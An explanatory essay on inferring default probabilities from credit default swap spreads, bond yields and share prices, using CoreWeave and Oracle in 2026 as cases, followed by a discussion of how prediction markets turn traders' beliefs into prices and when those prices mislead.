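A constant intensity is a simplifying assumption. Swaps trade at several maturities, so a trader can work out a separate intensity for each year. Suppose one-year protection on a company costs 600 basis points a year and two-year protection costs 900. With 40% recovery, the first contract implies an intensity of 10% in the first year, and the second would imply 15% if the intensity were the same in both years. To match both prices, the second year's intensity must be about 21%. This partly answers the objection that a single bond price gave Damodaran only one failure rate for every year of Global Crossing's future.

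### CoreWeave's price in late 2026

CoreWeave builds data centres, fills them with AI chips and rents them to companies such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds this largely by borrowing. CoreWeave's debt was about $42.7 billion in early December 2026, more than triple the level a year earlier, according to *认购订单超100亿美元！* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Analysts expected the company to use up another $27 billion of cash in 2027.

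Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*, reported that the five-year spread hit a record 1,314 basis points on 25 November, and translated this into a roughly 68% probability of default within five years. That is in line with earlier quotes. *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters story published by KSL, put the spread above 1,000 in mid-October. Owen (2026), in *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*, cited a peak above 1,140 that week and an S&P Global analyst's remark that 1,000 or more is generally a sign of distress.

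With 40% recovery, 1,314 basis points imply a default intensity of 21.9% a year and a five-year default probability of 66.5%. Two trading conventions could account for most of the remaining gap to 68%. Traders calculate the fee on a 360-day year, and a five-year contract bought in late November 2026 runs until 20 December 2031. With both included, the formula gives about 67.5%.

The recovery rate matters far more than those conventions, because the spread fixes only the product of λ and (1 − R).

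| Assumed recovery | Default intensity | Chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.1% a year | 48% |
| 20% | 16.4% a year | 56% |
| 40% | 21.9% a year | 66.5% |
| 60% | 32.9% a year | 81% |

If CoreWeave fails, holders of its unsecured bonds may recover much less than the usual 40%, because much of its borrowing is secured on particular customer contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, found that these secured lenders have first claim on the cash from each deal. The 56% row is therefore at least as plausible as the 66.5% one.

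The unsecured bonds implied much the same default risk as the swaps. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports that bonds CoreWeave had sold in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by mid-October. In late November, its 2031 bonds yielded roughly 18%, according to Prior. Benchmark interest rates were about 4%, so investors were demanding about 14 percentage points extra, close to the swap spread.

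CoreWeave's shares were harder to interpret. They had recently closed at $44.15, about half their price at the end of September, while analysts' targets ranged from $39 to $268 and averaged $114.45. Suppose an investor thought the shares were worth $114.45 if the company survived and nothing if it failed. Buying at $44.15, she would break even on average if the chance of failure were 61%. With the highest target, that chance would be 84%, and with the lowest, the shares would be overpriced even if failure were impossible. Analysts' targets are for the price a year ahead, which is not quite the same as the shares' value if the company survives, but their range shows how little one can infer about the chance of failure from the share price alone.

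At the same time, investors were competing to lend CoreWeave money cheaply. In early December banks offered investors a six-year loan secured on AI chips and a contract with Meta. 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026) put the opening yield at 7.6% or more, while the company's unsecured 2032 bonds yielded about 16%. Orders passed $10 billion, and the banks raised $4.35 billion at 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, a quarter of a point less than they first proposed. The loan has an investment-grade rating, although the agencies rate CoreWeave itself as junk.

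Both prices could reflect the same view of how likely CoreWeave is to default. A separate company created for the deal owes the money and repays the principal over the life of the loan. If lenders expect to recover about 86% after a default, then a default intensity of 21.9% a year justifies a spread of only 3 points, because 0.219 × 0.14 ≈ 0.03. They may also expect the separate company to keep paying after CoreWeave stops. Neither protection is complete, because Meta's obligation to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing power, as Cape Fear Advisors point out.

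All of these prices moved within days, though CoreWeave's customers and debts had hardly changed. In the week of the loan, the cost of five-year protection fell by more than 2 percentage points but remained over twice its June level, and the shares closed at $54.62 on 3 December (金融界 reported both). If the spread had started that week at 1,314 basis points, it would have ended below 1,114, lowering the implied five-year default probability from 66.5% to about 60%.

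### Why an implied probability is not a belief

The formula assumes that the seller of protection cares only about average gains and losses. In practice, sellers demand a premium beyond what would cover their average losses, because they are likely to lose money at a bad time. The probability calculated from a price as if sellers demanded no such premium is called the risk-neutral probability. The real-world probability is what an informed person would state after removing the premium.

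A case with two outcomes shows the difference. Suppose everyone agrees that a crash has a 2% chance of happening next year, and that an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them in the crash as otherwise. One claim pays $1 if the crash happens and another pays $1 if it does not. Investors value the first in proportion to 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 and the second in proportion to 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. Anyone who holds both is certain to receive $1, so, ignoring interest, the two prices must add up to $1. The crash claim therefore costs

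0.04/(0.04 + 0.98) ≈ 0.039,

or 3.9 cents. An observer who treated that price as a probability would conclude that investors expected a crash with a probability of 3.9%, nearly twice what every one of them believes. In general, if *p* is the real-world probability and money is worth *m* times as much when the event happens, the risk-neutral probability is

q = pm/(pm + 1 − p).

Prices calculated this way add up to 1 and obey the other rules of probability, which makes them coherent in de Finetti's sense, so traders can use them consistently to price other contracts on the same event. But they don't represent anyone's opinion of how likely the event is. The betting price of Ramsey's supplier also differed from his opinion, because he dreaded losing his customer's payment.

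Defaults tend to happen together, which limits how much risk investors can remove by holding many loans. If defaults were independent, someone holding 1,000 equal loans, each with a 2% chance of default, could expect about 20 defaults and would almost never see more than 35. Competition among such lenders would shrink the premium to very little. But Giesecke and colleagues found in *Corporate Bond Default Risk* that American companies defaulted on 36% of the face value of the corporate bond market during the railway crisis of 1873–1875. Diversifying within that market could not have removed the risk, and an investor who sold protection would have had to pay out just when other investments were failing.

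CoreWeave's default would probably come at such a time for anyone who owns technology shares, since a collapse in demand for AI computing would also hurt its customers and suppliers. If money would be worth twice as much to investors after a default as it would be otherwise, a price-implied probability of 66.5% corresponds to a belief of about 50%. If it would be worth three times as much, the belief is 40%. If it would be worth twice as much and recovery is 20%, the belief is 39%. The reported 68% is therefore compatible with a wide range of beliefs, and someone who thought the company would probably survive could still have consistently paid the full price for protection.

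### Default risk from share prices

Share prices can also be used to estimate a default probability. In 1974 the economist Robert Merton treated a company's shares as an option on its assets. Suppose the company must repay a debt of *D* in *T* years. At that date, shareholders will keep whatever the assets are worth above *D*, but because of limited liability they will not have to cover a shortfall. The risk of default depends on how far the value of the assets exceeds the debt and how much that value fluctuates.

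Merton assumed that the value of the assets, *V*, moves continuously and that its percentage changes follow a normal distribution with yearly volatility σ. The risk-neutral probability of default is N(−d), where

d = [ln(V/D) + (r − σ²/2)T]/(σ√T)

and N gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. Nobody can observe *V* or σ directly, because a company's factories and contracts do not trade as a single asset. But investors can see the market value of its shares, *E*, and the volatility of those shares, σ_E. Two equations connect them to the hidden quantities:

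E = V × N(d + σ√T) − De^(−rT) × N(d)

σ_E × E = N(d + σ√T) × σ × V.

An invented company has shares worth $40 million, with a volatility of 60%, and a debt of $100 million due in a year. The interest rate is 4%. Solving the two equations numerically gives assets worth about $136 million with a volatility of 18%, and the implied chance of default is 3.4%. If the shares fall to $20 million and their volatility rises to 100%, the assets are worth about $113 million, or 17% less, and their volatility is 22%. The implied chance of default is then 27%, about eight times as high.

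These probabilities are risk-neutral because in the formula the assets grow at the interest rate. To get a real-world probability, an analyst replaces *r* in *d* with the return that investors expect on the assets. If that return is 9% in the first case, the probability of default falls from 3.4% to 1.8%. But expected returns are about as hard to estimate as default probabilities.

Commercial versions avoid using the normal distribution at the last step. Moody's Analytics, for example, first calculates a company's distance to default, which is roughly how many standard deviations its assets are above the level at which it would default. It then looks up how often companies at the same distance defaulted in the past. A normal distribution gives a company four standard deviations from default about one chance in 30,000 of defaulting. If a database held 5,000 yearly records of companies at that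 distance and 20 of them had defaulted, the estimate would be 0.4%, more than a hundred times higher.

This method again uses a reference class, but companies are grouped by market prices. Two companies in unrelated industries count as similar if their share prices imply the same distance to default. The result is a real-world probability in the sense that its scale comes from counted defaults, but it still depends on market sentiment. A panic that lowers share prices moves every company closer to default in the model, even if its business hasn't changed.

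### How large the gap is

Researchers can estimate the premium by comparing price-implied probabilities with records of default. Hull, Predescu and White (2005) found in *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums* that the average price-implied probability of default was almost ten times the historical one for seven-year bonds with an A rating, which agencies give to fairly safe borrowers.

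The ratio of spread to expected loss is smaller for weak companies, even though investors demand a larger premium from them. Suppose a safe company has an expected loss of 5 basis points a year and pays a premium of 45, so its spread is ten times its expected loss. A weak company with an expected loss of 600 basis points and a premium of 300 has a ratio of only 1.5. Reading prices as beliefs therefore produces the largest relative errors when default is rarest, and dividing CoreWeave's 66.5% by ten would correct it too much.

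Giesecke and colleagues found a smaller difference across the whole American market from 1866 to 2008. Spreads were roughly twice as large as losses from default, with an average premium of about 80 basis points. If CoreWeave's spread had been split in that proportion, its expected loss would have been 657 basis points a year, and with 40% recovery its five-year chance of default would have been 42%. This estimate is probably too low, because the ratio is an average across mostly much safer companies.

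An average also hides how much the premium changes over time. Moody's estimates of expected loss imply that American investors received a median premium of 0.75 per unit of expected loss in March 2005 and 9.7 in January 2009, on top of compensation for the expected loss itself. At those premiums, a company with an expected loss of 20 basis points would have had a spread of 35 basis points in March 2005 and 214 in January 2009, with no change in its risk of default. Some of the increase could be an error in the estimates, since a model fitted to past defaults may have understated the risk in early 2009, but no plausible error explains all of it.

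This may be why spreads have forecast defaults poorly. In the published version of their work, Giesecke and colleagues found that share returns, share volatility and changes in economic output strongly predicted default rates, while credit spreads did not. They tested default rates across the market over time. CoreWeave's spread of 1,314 basis points can still indicate that it is riskier than Oracle, whose spread is 288, even if a general rise in spreads poorly predicts how many companies will default next year.

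Historical default rates are an uncertain measure of default risk. Safe companies seldom default, and their defaults often come in clusters, so a few decades of records may include too many crises or none. Estimates of how much of a credit spread comes from default risk depend heavily on which records a researcher uses.

One way around the problem is to measure what bondholders earned. If spreads only covered losses from default, corporate bonds would return no more than government bonds over time. Marsh, Dimson and Staunton, in *Corporate bonds and the credit premium*, used more than a century of data from many countries and found that corporate bonds had returned persistently more. Ghaderi, Plante, Roussanov and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing a Century of U.S. Corporate Bonds*, assembled data on over 100,000 American bonds across 128 years. In recent decades alone, the extra return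 appeared to be mostly a reward for lending long-term, which investors could have earned on long-term government bonds. The full record also showed a sizable reward for credit risk. Establishing the average premium clearly took more than a century of returns, so there is little hope of measuring the premium in one company's spread on one day.

### The credit spread puzzle

Economists have also tried to predict the premium from theory. When they calibrate a Merton-type model to recorded default rates and recoveries, it usually predicts spreads well below those in the market, especially for safe companies. This shortfall is called the credit spread puzzle. It arises partly because Merton's model assumes that asset values never jump, whereas real companies can lose much of their value overnight through fraud or a lost contract. In the model, a company whose assets are well above its debts can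 default only after a long decline, so the predicted spread on its short-term debt is close to zero.

Leland (2007), in *On Structural Models of Debt*, asks whether adding sudden jumps or an illiquidity premium could correct the models. Illiquidity, the difficulty of selling quickly at a fair price, raises spreads without making default more likely. A model can therefore underpredict spreads and still accurately predict how often companies default.

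Adding more crashes to the model would raise the predicted default rate along with the spread, so the model would no longer match recorded defaults. In *Explaining the Level of Credit Spreads*, Cremers, Driessen and Maenhout kept default rates at their recorded level and estimated what investors pay to avoid crashes. They used options on the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, because some of those options pay out only when the index falls sharply. When they applied the same price of crash risk to bonds, the predicted spreads came closer to the observed ones. The result supports the idea that investors fear default mainly because it tends to come in a general crash, but it doesn't rule out illiquidity as another cause of the spreads.

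### Illiquidity and hedging

Comparing a company's bonds with its swaps helps to separate compensation for default from the rest of the bonds' extra yield over government debt. A corporate bond may go weeks without a trade, and an owner in a hurry to sell may have to accept a poor price. A swap requires little money at the start and traders can create more of them on demand, so its spread contains less compensation for illiquidity. In American data from around the time of Enron's collapse, default risk as measured by swap prices accounted for 51% of the extra yield on debt rated AAA or AA, and 83% on debt rated BB. Most of the remainder probably reflected illiquidity and differences in tax. The default shares include the risk premium as well as expected losses.

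Swaps have their own distortion, because many buyers want protection against something other than the named company's default. Oracle became the main example during the AI boom. Its five-year spread was 80 basis points in November 2025, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025), and KSL reported a record 288 in mid-October 2026. Assuming a 40% recovery rate, the implied five-year chance of default rose from 6% to 21%. But Bloomberg Law's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) had already described Oracle's swaps as traders' preferred way to hedge, and bet against, the AI boom as a whole. Oracle had borrowed tens of billions of dollars and had weaker credit ratings than Microsoft or Alphabet, so its spread was likely to react more strongly to bad news about AI.

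Such a buyer can profit without any default. Suppose a fund with large holdings of AI shares had bought protection on $10 million of Oracle's debt at 80 basis points and sold it eleven months later, when the spread was 288. The new owner would pay the fund roughly $700,000, because the protection would cost 208 basis points a year less than the market price for about four more years. The fund might have thought throughout that Oracle would repay every dollar. If enough funds want the same hedge and few investors want to sell it, the spread rises until someone agrees to sell, and the implied probability of default rises with it. In October 2026, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (Dimauro, 2026) again reported investors buying swaps on CoreWeave and Oracle for protection.

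It is hard to say how much of Oracle's spread came from this demand. S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) argued in March that wider spreads on technology companies reflected investors' demand for more compensation and did not imply that default was imminent. A spread of a few hundred basis points is far too low to predict imminent default, but expected losses may still have risen. The same analysis found credit indices, which average the spreads of many companies, near their lowest levels in history. If investors had become more averse to credit risk in general, those indices should have risen too. Spreads rose mainly at companies borrowing for AI, which suggests some mixture of higher expected losses at those companies and greater fear of the AI crash in which those losses would occur.

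## How trading combines many guesses into one price

Oracle had one credit spread on any given day in 2026, although traders disagreed. Some bought protection because they feared a default, some bought it to hedge against an AI crash, and others sold it because they thought it was overpriced. The spread settled where the amount of protection buyers wanted matched the amount sellers were willing to provide.

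Exchanges called prediction markets list contracts on elections, the weather and many other events. Suppose one contract pays $1 if a certain company goes bankrupt this year and nothing otherwise, and sellers have offered 1,000 at 10 cents, 1,000 at 11 cents and 1,000 at 12 cents. A trader who puts the chance of bankruptcy at 20% expects to make 10 cents on each contract she buys at 10 cents. If she buys 2,500, she uses up the two cheapest offers, and the next buyer has to pay 12 cents. She will stop when the price approaches 20 cents, or sooner if she has staked as much as she is willing to lose. Anyone who thinks she has pushed the price too high can sell.

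The classic account of what such trading achieves is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), in which the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning. Much of what a planner would need to know concerns particular times and places, such as which ships are half empty or which machines are idle, and it is scattered among people who could never pass it all on. Prices let others act on this knowledge without having it. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why the price rose. Hayek doubted that such adjustments were ever perfect, but he thought it remarkable that people moved in the right direction at all.

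Knowledge about a company's health is scattered in the same way. A supplier knows that the company has asked for more time to pay, and a rival knows that the company has just lost a contract. If both of them trade, the price can reflect both facts. But Hayek's argument doesn't establish that the price will be an accurate probability. A manufacturer only needs to know that tin has become more expensive, whereas someone who reads a price of 10 cents as a 10% chance needs the number itself to be right.

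In some markets, prices give accurate forecasts. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, used five years of prices from the American exchange Kalshi to work out traders' forecasts for seven cities. In six of them, the traders' forecast was more accurate than the best single public forecast. When the two differed, the public forecast moved four times as far towards the traders' forecast as the traders' forecast moved towards it. However, these traders find out every day how accurate they were, unlike people betting on bankruptcies.

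### A price that equals an average

How far a trader moves the price depends on how much she bets, so an exact model needs a rule for the size of bets. The Kelly criterion is the rule that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth. If *P* is the price and *b* is her belief, a trader who thinks the contract is cheap spends a fraction (b − P)/(1 − P) of her wealth on it. A trader who thinks it is dear sells it, and puts a fraction (P − b)/P of his wealth at risk. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that if everyone bets this way, purchases equal sales only at the price

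P = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …,

where each *w* is one trader's share of the total wealth.

Three traders have $50, $30 and $20, and put the chance of a bankruptcy at 2%, 10% and 30%. The price is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%. The second trader agrees with that price and does not trade. The third spends 22% of her money, or $4.44, on 44.4 contracts. The first trader sells them to her and would have to pay out $44.44 if the bankruptcy happened, for a net loss of $40. He is risking 80% of his wealth, but he sees only a 2% chance of losing it.

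If the company survives, the traders end up with about $54.4, $30 and $15.6. When they bet on a similar company the next year with the same beliefs, the price is about 8.8%. If the company fails instead, they end up with $10, $30 and $60, and the next year's price is 21.2%.

The traders' new shares of the wealth match the confidence that an observer using Bayes' rule would have in each of them. Suppose she starts with 50% confidence that the first trader's probability is right, 30% for the second and 20% for the third. The traders put the company's chance of survival at 98%, 90% and 70%, which average 90% with those weights. After the company survives, her confidence in the first trader rises to 0.5 × 0.98/0.90, or 54.4%, and her confidence in the third falls to 0.2 × 0.70/0.90, or 15.6%. The price therefore changes as her estimate would, even though none of the traders has changed their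 mind.

Beygelzimer and her co-authors simulated 100 such traders with equal wealth and fixed beliefs spread between 0 and 1. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those with beliefs near two-thirds. The researchers also proved a limit on how inaccurate the price can be compared with any one trader. If the penalty for each forecast is ln(1/x), where *x* is the probability given to what happened, the price's total penalty exceeds a trader's by at most ln(1/w), where *w* is the trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader who began with 20%, the difference is at most about 1.6, however many events they bet on.

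These results depend on repeated betting. A company's bankruptcy happens once, so repeated betting improves its price only if the traders' wealth reflects how well they have judged other companies. A trader who inherited a fortune has as much influence on the price as one who earned the same amount by forecasting well. Influence also depends on confidence, since many bettors stake only part of the Kelly amount. If the first trader staked half of it, he would affect the price as if he had $25, and the price would be 12.7%.

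The price also equals the average only if the event does not affect the traders' other wealth. If the bankruptcy were likely to happen during a general crash, the price would include a risk premium, as credit spreads do.

### Manski's range

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Charles Manski (2005) objected that people were calling prices probabilities without showing how the two were related. He analysed traders who have fixed budgets and don't mind risk. Such a trader puts her whole budget on whichever side looks cheap, so the price equals the share of the money held by traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. For the same three traders, that price is 20%. The third trader spends all of her $20 on 100 contracts, and the other two put up 80 cents for each contract they sell, or $80 in total. The price would be the same whether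 the third trader thought the probability was 25% or 95%.

Manski showed that in his model, an observer can infer from a price *P* only that the average belief is between P² and 2P − P². For a price of 10%, the range is 1% to 19%. At the low end, people who think the event is impossible hold nine-tenths of the money, and people who believe its probability is just over 10% hold the rest. At the high end, people who believe the probability is just under 10% hold nine-tenths, and people who are certain the event will happen hold the rest.

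Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this was a worst case. People who dislike risk stake more when they disagree more with the price, so the strength of their beliefs affects the price. When beliefs were spread over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief for the various attitudes to risk they tried. They also compared prices with the stated beliefs of contestants in an American football forecasting contest, an average of 1,320 people per game. The two were close, and where they differed, prices were further from 50% than beliefs, the opposite of what Manski's traders would produce. This test is indirect because the contestants were not the people trading.

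For an event with a probability near 50%, the reply is convincing. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves advise caution about prices near 0 or 1, especially if beliefs are widely dispersed. At a price of 1%, Manski's range allows an average belief anywhere from 0.01% to almost 2%, which is narrow in percentage points, but the top is almost 200 times the bottom. An observer can't easily correct for the gap between the price and the average belief, because traders who don't much mind risk tend to push the prices of unlikely events too high, while very cautious traders tend to push them too low.

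*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) argues that the dispute doesn't matter, because a price that predicts well need not equal the average belief. That is reasonable for elections and football, where people can check how well past prices predicted results. For very unlikely events, there is much less of a record to check, so anyone relying on the price depends more on the theory.

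### Why people bother to be right

A trader who forecasts better than the market price can profit from the difference. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied which traders made such profits, using trading records that Kalshi supplied from its election markets for the month before the November 2024 American elections.

| Trades placed | Share of traders | Share of volume | Profit per dollar traded |
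|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris in the presidential market, while the most active group put 64% on Donald Trump. Trump won, so luck may account for part of the active group's profit. Crane and Strumpf also found that casual traders from Republican areas bet more on Republicans, but that among people with over 100 trades, the politics of their home area had no relation to how they bet. This finding does not depend on who won. Incentives seem to have been weaker on PredictIt, an exchange that capped each trader at $850 per contract. In 2016, registered Democrats there put 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans 58%.

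People can stake money on a forecast without being well informed. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) makes this point about Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange where 1% of the accounts hold 79.2% of the participating capital. Markets can also be accurate without real money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite a comparison of football markets in which play-money prices were about as accurate as real-money ones. This weakens the complaint that people who forecast human extinction have nothing at stake.

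Prices can't be entirely right if research is profitable only because prices are wrong. Grossman and Stiglitz presented this as a paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If a share price reflected everything that research could uncover, investors could learn it all from the price, and nobody would pay for research. But then the price would reflect no research, and the first person to do some could profit from it.

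Their solution relies on noise, meaning changes in supply or demand that have nothing to do with information, such as a fund selling shares because its clients need cash. Noise prevents other investors from working out exactly what the researchers know. People take up research until those who pay for it do no better, after costs, than those who only watch the price. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". In the case they solve, when some traders do research and others don't, the squared correlation between the price and the researchers' information is

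ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where *c* is the cost of research, *a* measures traders' dislike of risk, and *n* is the variance in the share's return that research can explain divided by the variance that it can't. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.1, ρ² is 0.78, and halving the cost raises it to 0.89. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula, because more noise makes research more profitable and attracts researchers until the price is as informative as before.

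A market also has to be large enough for traders to earn back the cost of research. Kalshi's 24 contracts on seats in the House of Representatives attracted less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Someone who made 20% on all the trading in one district would have earned about $2,000, barely enough to pay for a poll. A poll-based model from the website FiveThirtyEight was more accurate than Kalshi's prices in those races, but not in the presidential and Senate races.

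### What keeps a price wrong

An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Short selling can be expensive or impossible. According to Bart and Masse's *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (1981), Edward Miller argued in 1977 that the share price in such cases reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority.

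Suppose a share will be worth $100 if the company survives and nothing if it fails. Five investors put the chance of failure at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If nobody can sell short and the two most optimistic investors can afford all the shares, the price will be between $70 and $80, which implies a 20% to 30% chance of failure. If the two most pessimistic investors then raise their estimates to 80% and 90%, the average estimate rises from 30% to 46%, but the price doesn't change.

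According to CFA Institute's *Breadth of Ownership and Stock Returns* (2003), if Miller is right, a share should do badly after the number of investors holding it falls, because more pessimists are staying out of the market. Shares that divide opinion should also do badly, but *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* (Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, 2006) found that the shares analysts disagreed about most had higher returns. Buyers may bid less when they know that pessimists can't trade. The bias should be weaker for credit default swaps, since someone who expects a default can buy protection without borrowing anything.

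Traders who can bet either way may still run out of money. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) imagine identical contracts on German bonds that cost 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur, who profits from such differences, buys in London and sells in Frankfurt, with a deposit of 6,500 marks. He is certain to gain 5,000 marks eventually. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, he must immediately pay in another 5,000 marks or close the trade at a loss.

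Most arbitrageurs manage other people's money, which makes this worse. Clients who don't understand the trade see only the loss and may withdraw their money just when the expected profit has doubled. Shleifer and Vishny model this by multiplying a fund's percentage loss by a number that measures how strongly clients react. If the number is 3, a fully invested fund of $100 million that loses 10% is left with $70 million, because clients withdraw $20 million on top of the $10 million loss. The manager then has to sell, which can push the price further from its true value. Anyone who sold protection on Oracle in November 2025, thinking hedgers had made it too expensive, faced the same danger as the spread climbed over the following months.

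Some short sellers with little capital can still lower the price of an overvalued stock. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes how they research overvalued companies and publish what they find, which leads other shareholders to sell.

A very rich trader can cause the opposite problem. According to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a French trader bet $45 million on Trump on Polymarket in 2024 and temporarily raised the price. His bet won, but it would have moved a wealth-weighted average just as much if he had known nothing. Other traders are supposed to correct uninformed bets, but they can be slow. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) recounts that when researchers placed random trades on the play-money exchange Manifold, prices stayed distorted for weeks, especially in markets with few traders.

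Errors that all traders share are the hardest to correct, because nobody sees a profit in correcting them. The price is a weighted average of the traders' beliefs, so it can't fall outside the range of those beliefs. If the true chance of bankruptcy were 40%, the three traders with beliefs of 2%, 10% and 30% would never push the price above 30%, however long they bet. *Crowds Believe in You* reports that traders in online prediction markets overestimated how often people achieve their own goals. Investors who all believe in a struggling company's recovery plan could make a similar mistake.

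### Asking a panel instead

A researcher could also ask the three traders for their beliefs and take a simple average. That gives 14% instead of 10%, because the richest trader no longer counts for more than the others, and it stays at 14% after the company survives. She could also use a weighted average, starting with weights of 50, 30 and 20 and multiplying each by the probability that trader had given to the company's survival. Averaging the beliefs with these new weights would give the market's 8.8% without any trading.

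*Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities for 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. However, forecasters who worked in teams did better than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, and corrected the average for systematic over- or underconfidence. The teams' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions.

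A market price can leave out some of what traders know. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining traders' stated beliefs with market prices gave better forecasts than the prices alone.

Another advantage of asking people about a company's chance of default is that they can leave out the risk premium. A fund manager who buys expensive protection on CoreWeave as a hedge can tell a researcher that she thinks default is less likely than the price implies. But she would lose nothing by answering carelessly, and she would probably have looked at the spread before answering.

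## How lenders, accountants and courts act on prices and judged probabilities

Most share trading is between investors and brings the company no money. The price of CoreWeave's shares therefore affects CoreWeave only if someone acts on it.

*The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) surveys the evidence that people act on market prices. A manager knows her own firm better than any trader does, but traders together may know more about her competitors, her customers or the economy, and she can learn from her firm's share price. She may also care about the price because her pay depends on it.

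Takeovers can be used to test whether managers learn from prices. Suppose a company announces that it will buy a rival, and its own shares fall. If managers treat such falls as warnings, they should cancel these deals more often than deals that investors welcomed. Bond and colleagues report that Jennings and Mazzeo found no sign of this in 1991. Luo's much larger 2005 study did find signs of it, in cases where managers could still back out and investors probably knew something the managers did not.

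Cause and effect are hard to separate because weak demand can lower both a company's share price and its investment. Researchers have looked for price falls unrelated to the company, such as those that follow when a mutual fund's clients withdraw money and the fund has to sell shares. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang used this method in a paper also called *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*. They found that a fall from a fairly high valuation to a fairly low one raised the likelihood of a takeover by seven percentage points, compared with a usual likelihood of 6%. But Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, showed that the standard measure of this forced selling inadvertently included the share's own return in the same quarter. Once he removed that return, forced selling had little effect on prices, which makes the takeover estimate much less secure.

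An older study by Morck, Shleifer and Vishny concluded that the stock market was something of a sideshow, because share returns explained little about investment once the researchers accounted for cash flow and sales. Bond and colleagues reply that prices can still matter occasionally, just as a pilot's instruments seldom add much to the view from the window but sometimes prevent a crash. The reply is fair, but it makes the influence of prices harder to disprove.

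Companies respond slowly even to prices they follow closely. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, collected statements from about 3,000 companies on the return they require from new projects. When a company raised its required return, it invested less the following year. But changes in the cost of capital hardly affected required returns within two years, and most companies revised them less than once every five years. Most updated their estimate of their cost of capital every year, so they knew it had changed. A few weeks of fear in the credit market will therefore rarely alter the projects such a company approves, unless it needs to borrow during those weeks.

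Acting on a price can also make the price harder to interpret. Suppose a regulator promises to rescue any bank whose bond prices fall enough to suggest trouble. Traders who know that a bank is in trouble will then expect a rescue and keep paying a high price for its bonds, so the regulator won't see the price fall. The price may correctly forecast that bondholders will be repaid while hiding the problem the regulator needed to know about.

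### When fear of default makes default likelier

Lenders charge more when they fear a default, which makes the debt harder to repay. CoreWeave's bond yields rose from 9.675% to 15% between June and October 2026. A company that refinances $1 billion at the higher rate instead of the lower one pays about $53 million more a year. Under some loan contracts, the interest rate adjusts automatically. Since 2008, banks have increasingly tied the interest on a company's loan to its credit default swap spread, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog. If a borrower's spread rose by 208 basis points, as Oracle's did, such a loan of $500 million could cost an extra $10.4 million a year, even if the spread rose entirely because investors were hedging against an AI crash.

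Lenders can also ask for their money back. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses a simple model to show how this can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. Suppose a bank has $20 million in cash, $80 million in loans and $90 million in deposits. Its borrowers will eventually repay 95 cents on the dollar, or $76 million, so the bank can pay its depositors in full. But if depositors ask for more than $20 million today, the bank runs out of cash and closes. If a receiver then gets only 80% of the loans' eventual value, or about $61 million, depositors who still have $70 million in the bank recover about 87 cents on the dollar. Each depositor can therefore safely stay if the others stay, but is better off rushing to withdraw if she expects the others to do so.

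In general, let *C* be the bank's cash, *L* its loans, *D* its deposits, θ the amount borrowers will repay per dollar of loans, and ρ the share of the loans' value that closing the bank destroys. The bank is insolvent if θ is below (D − C)/L, and a run can close a solvent bank if

(D − C)/L ≤ θ < (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L).

For the bank in the example, the limits are 0.875 and about 1.09. If other banks will lend it 90% of what its loans are worth, the upper limit falls to 0.97, because the bank can then pay more depositors without closing.

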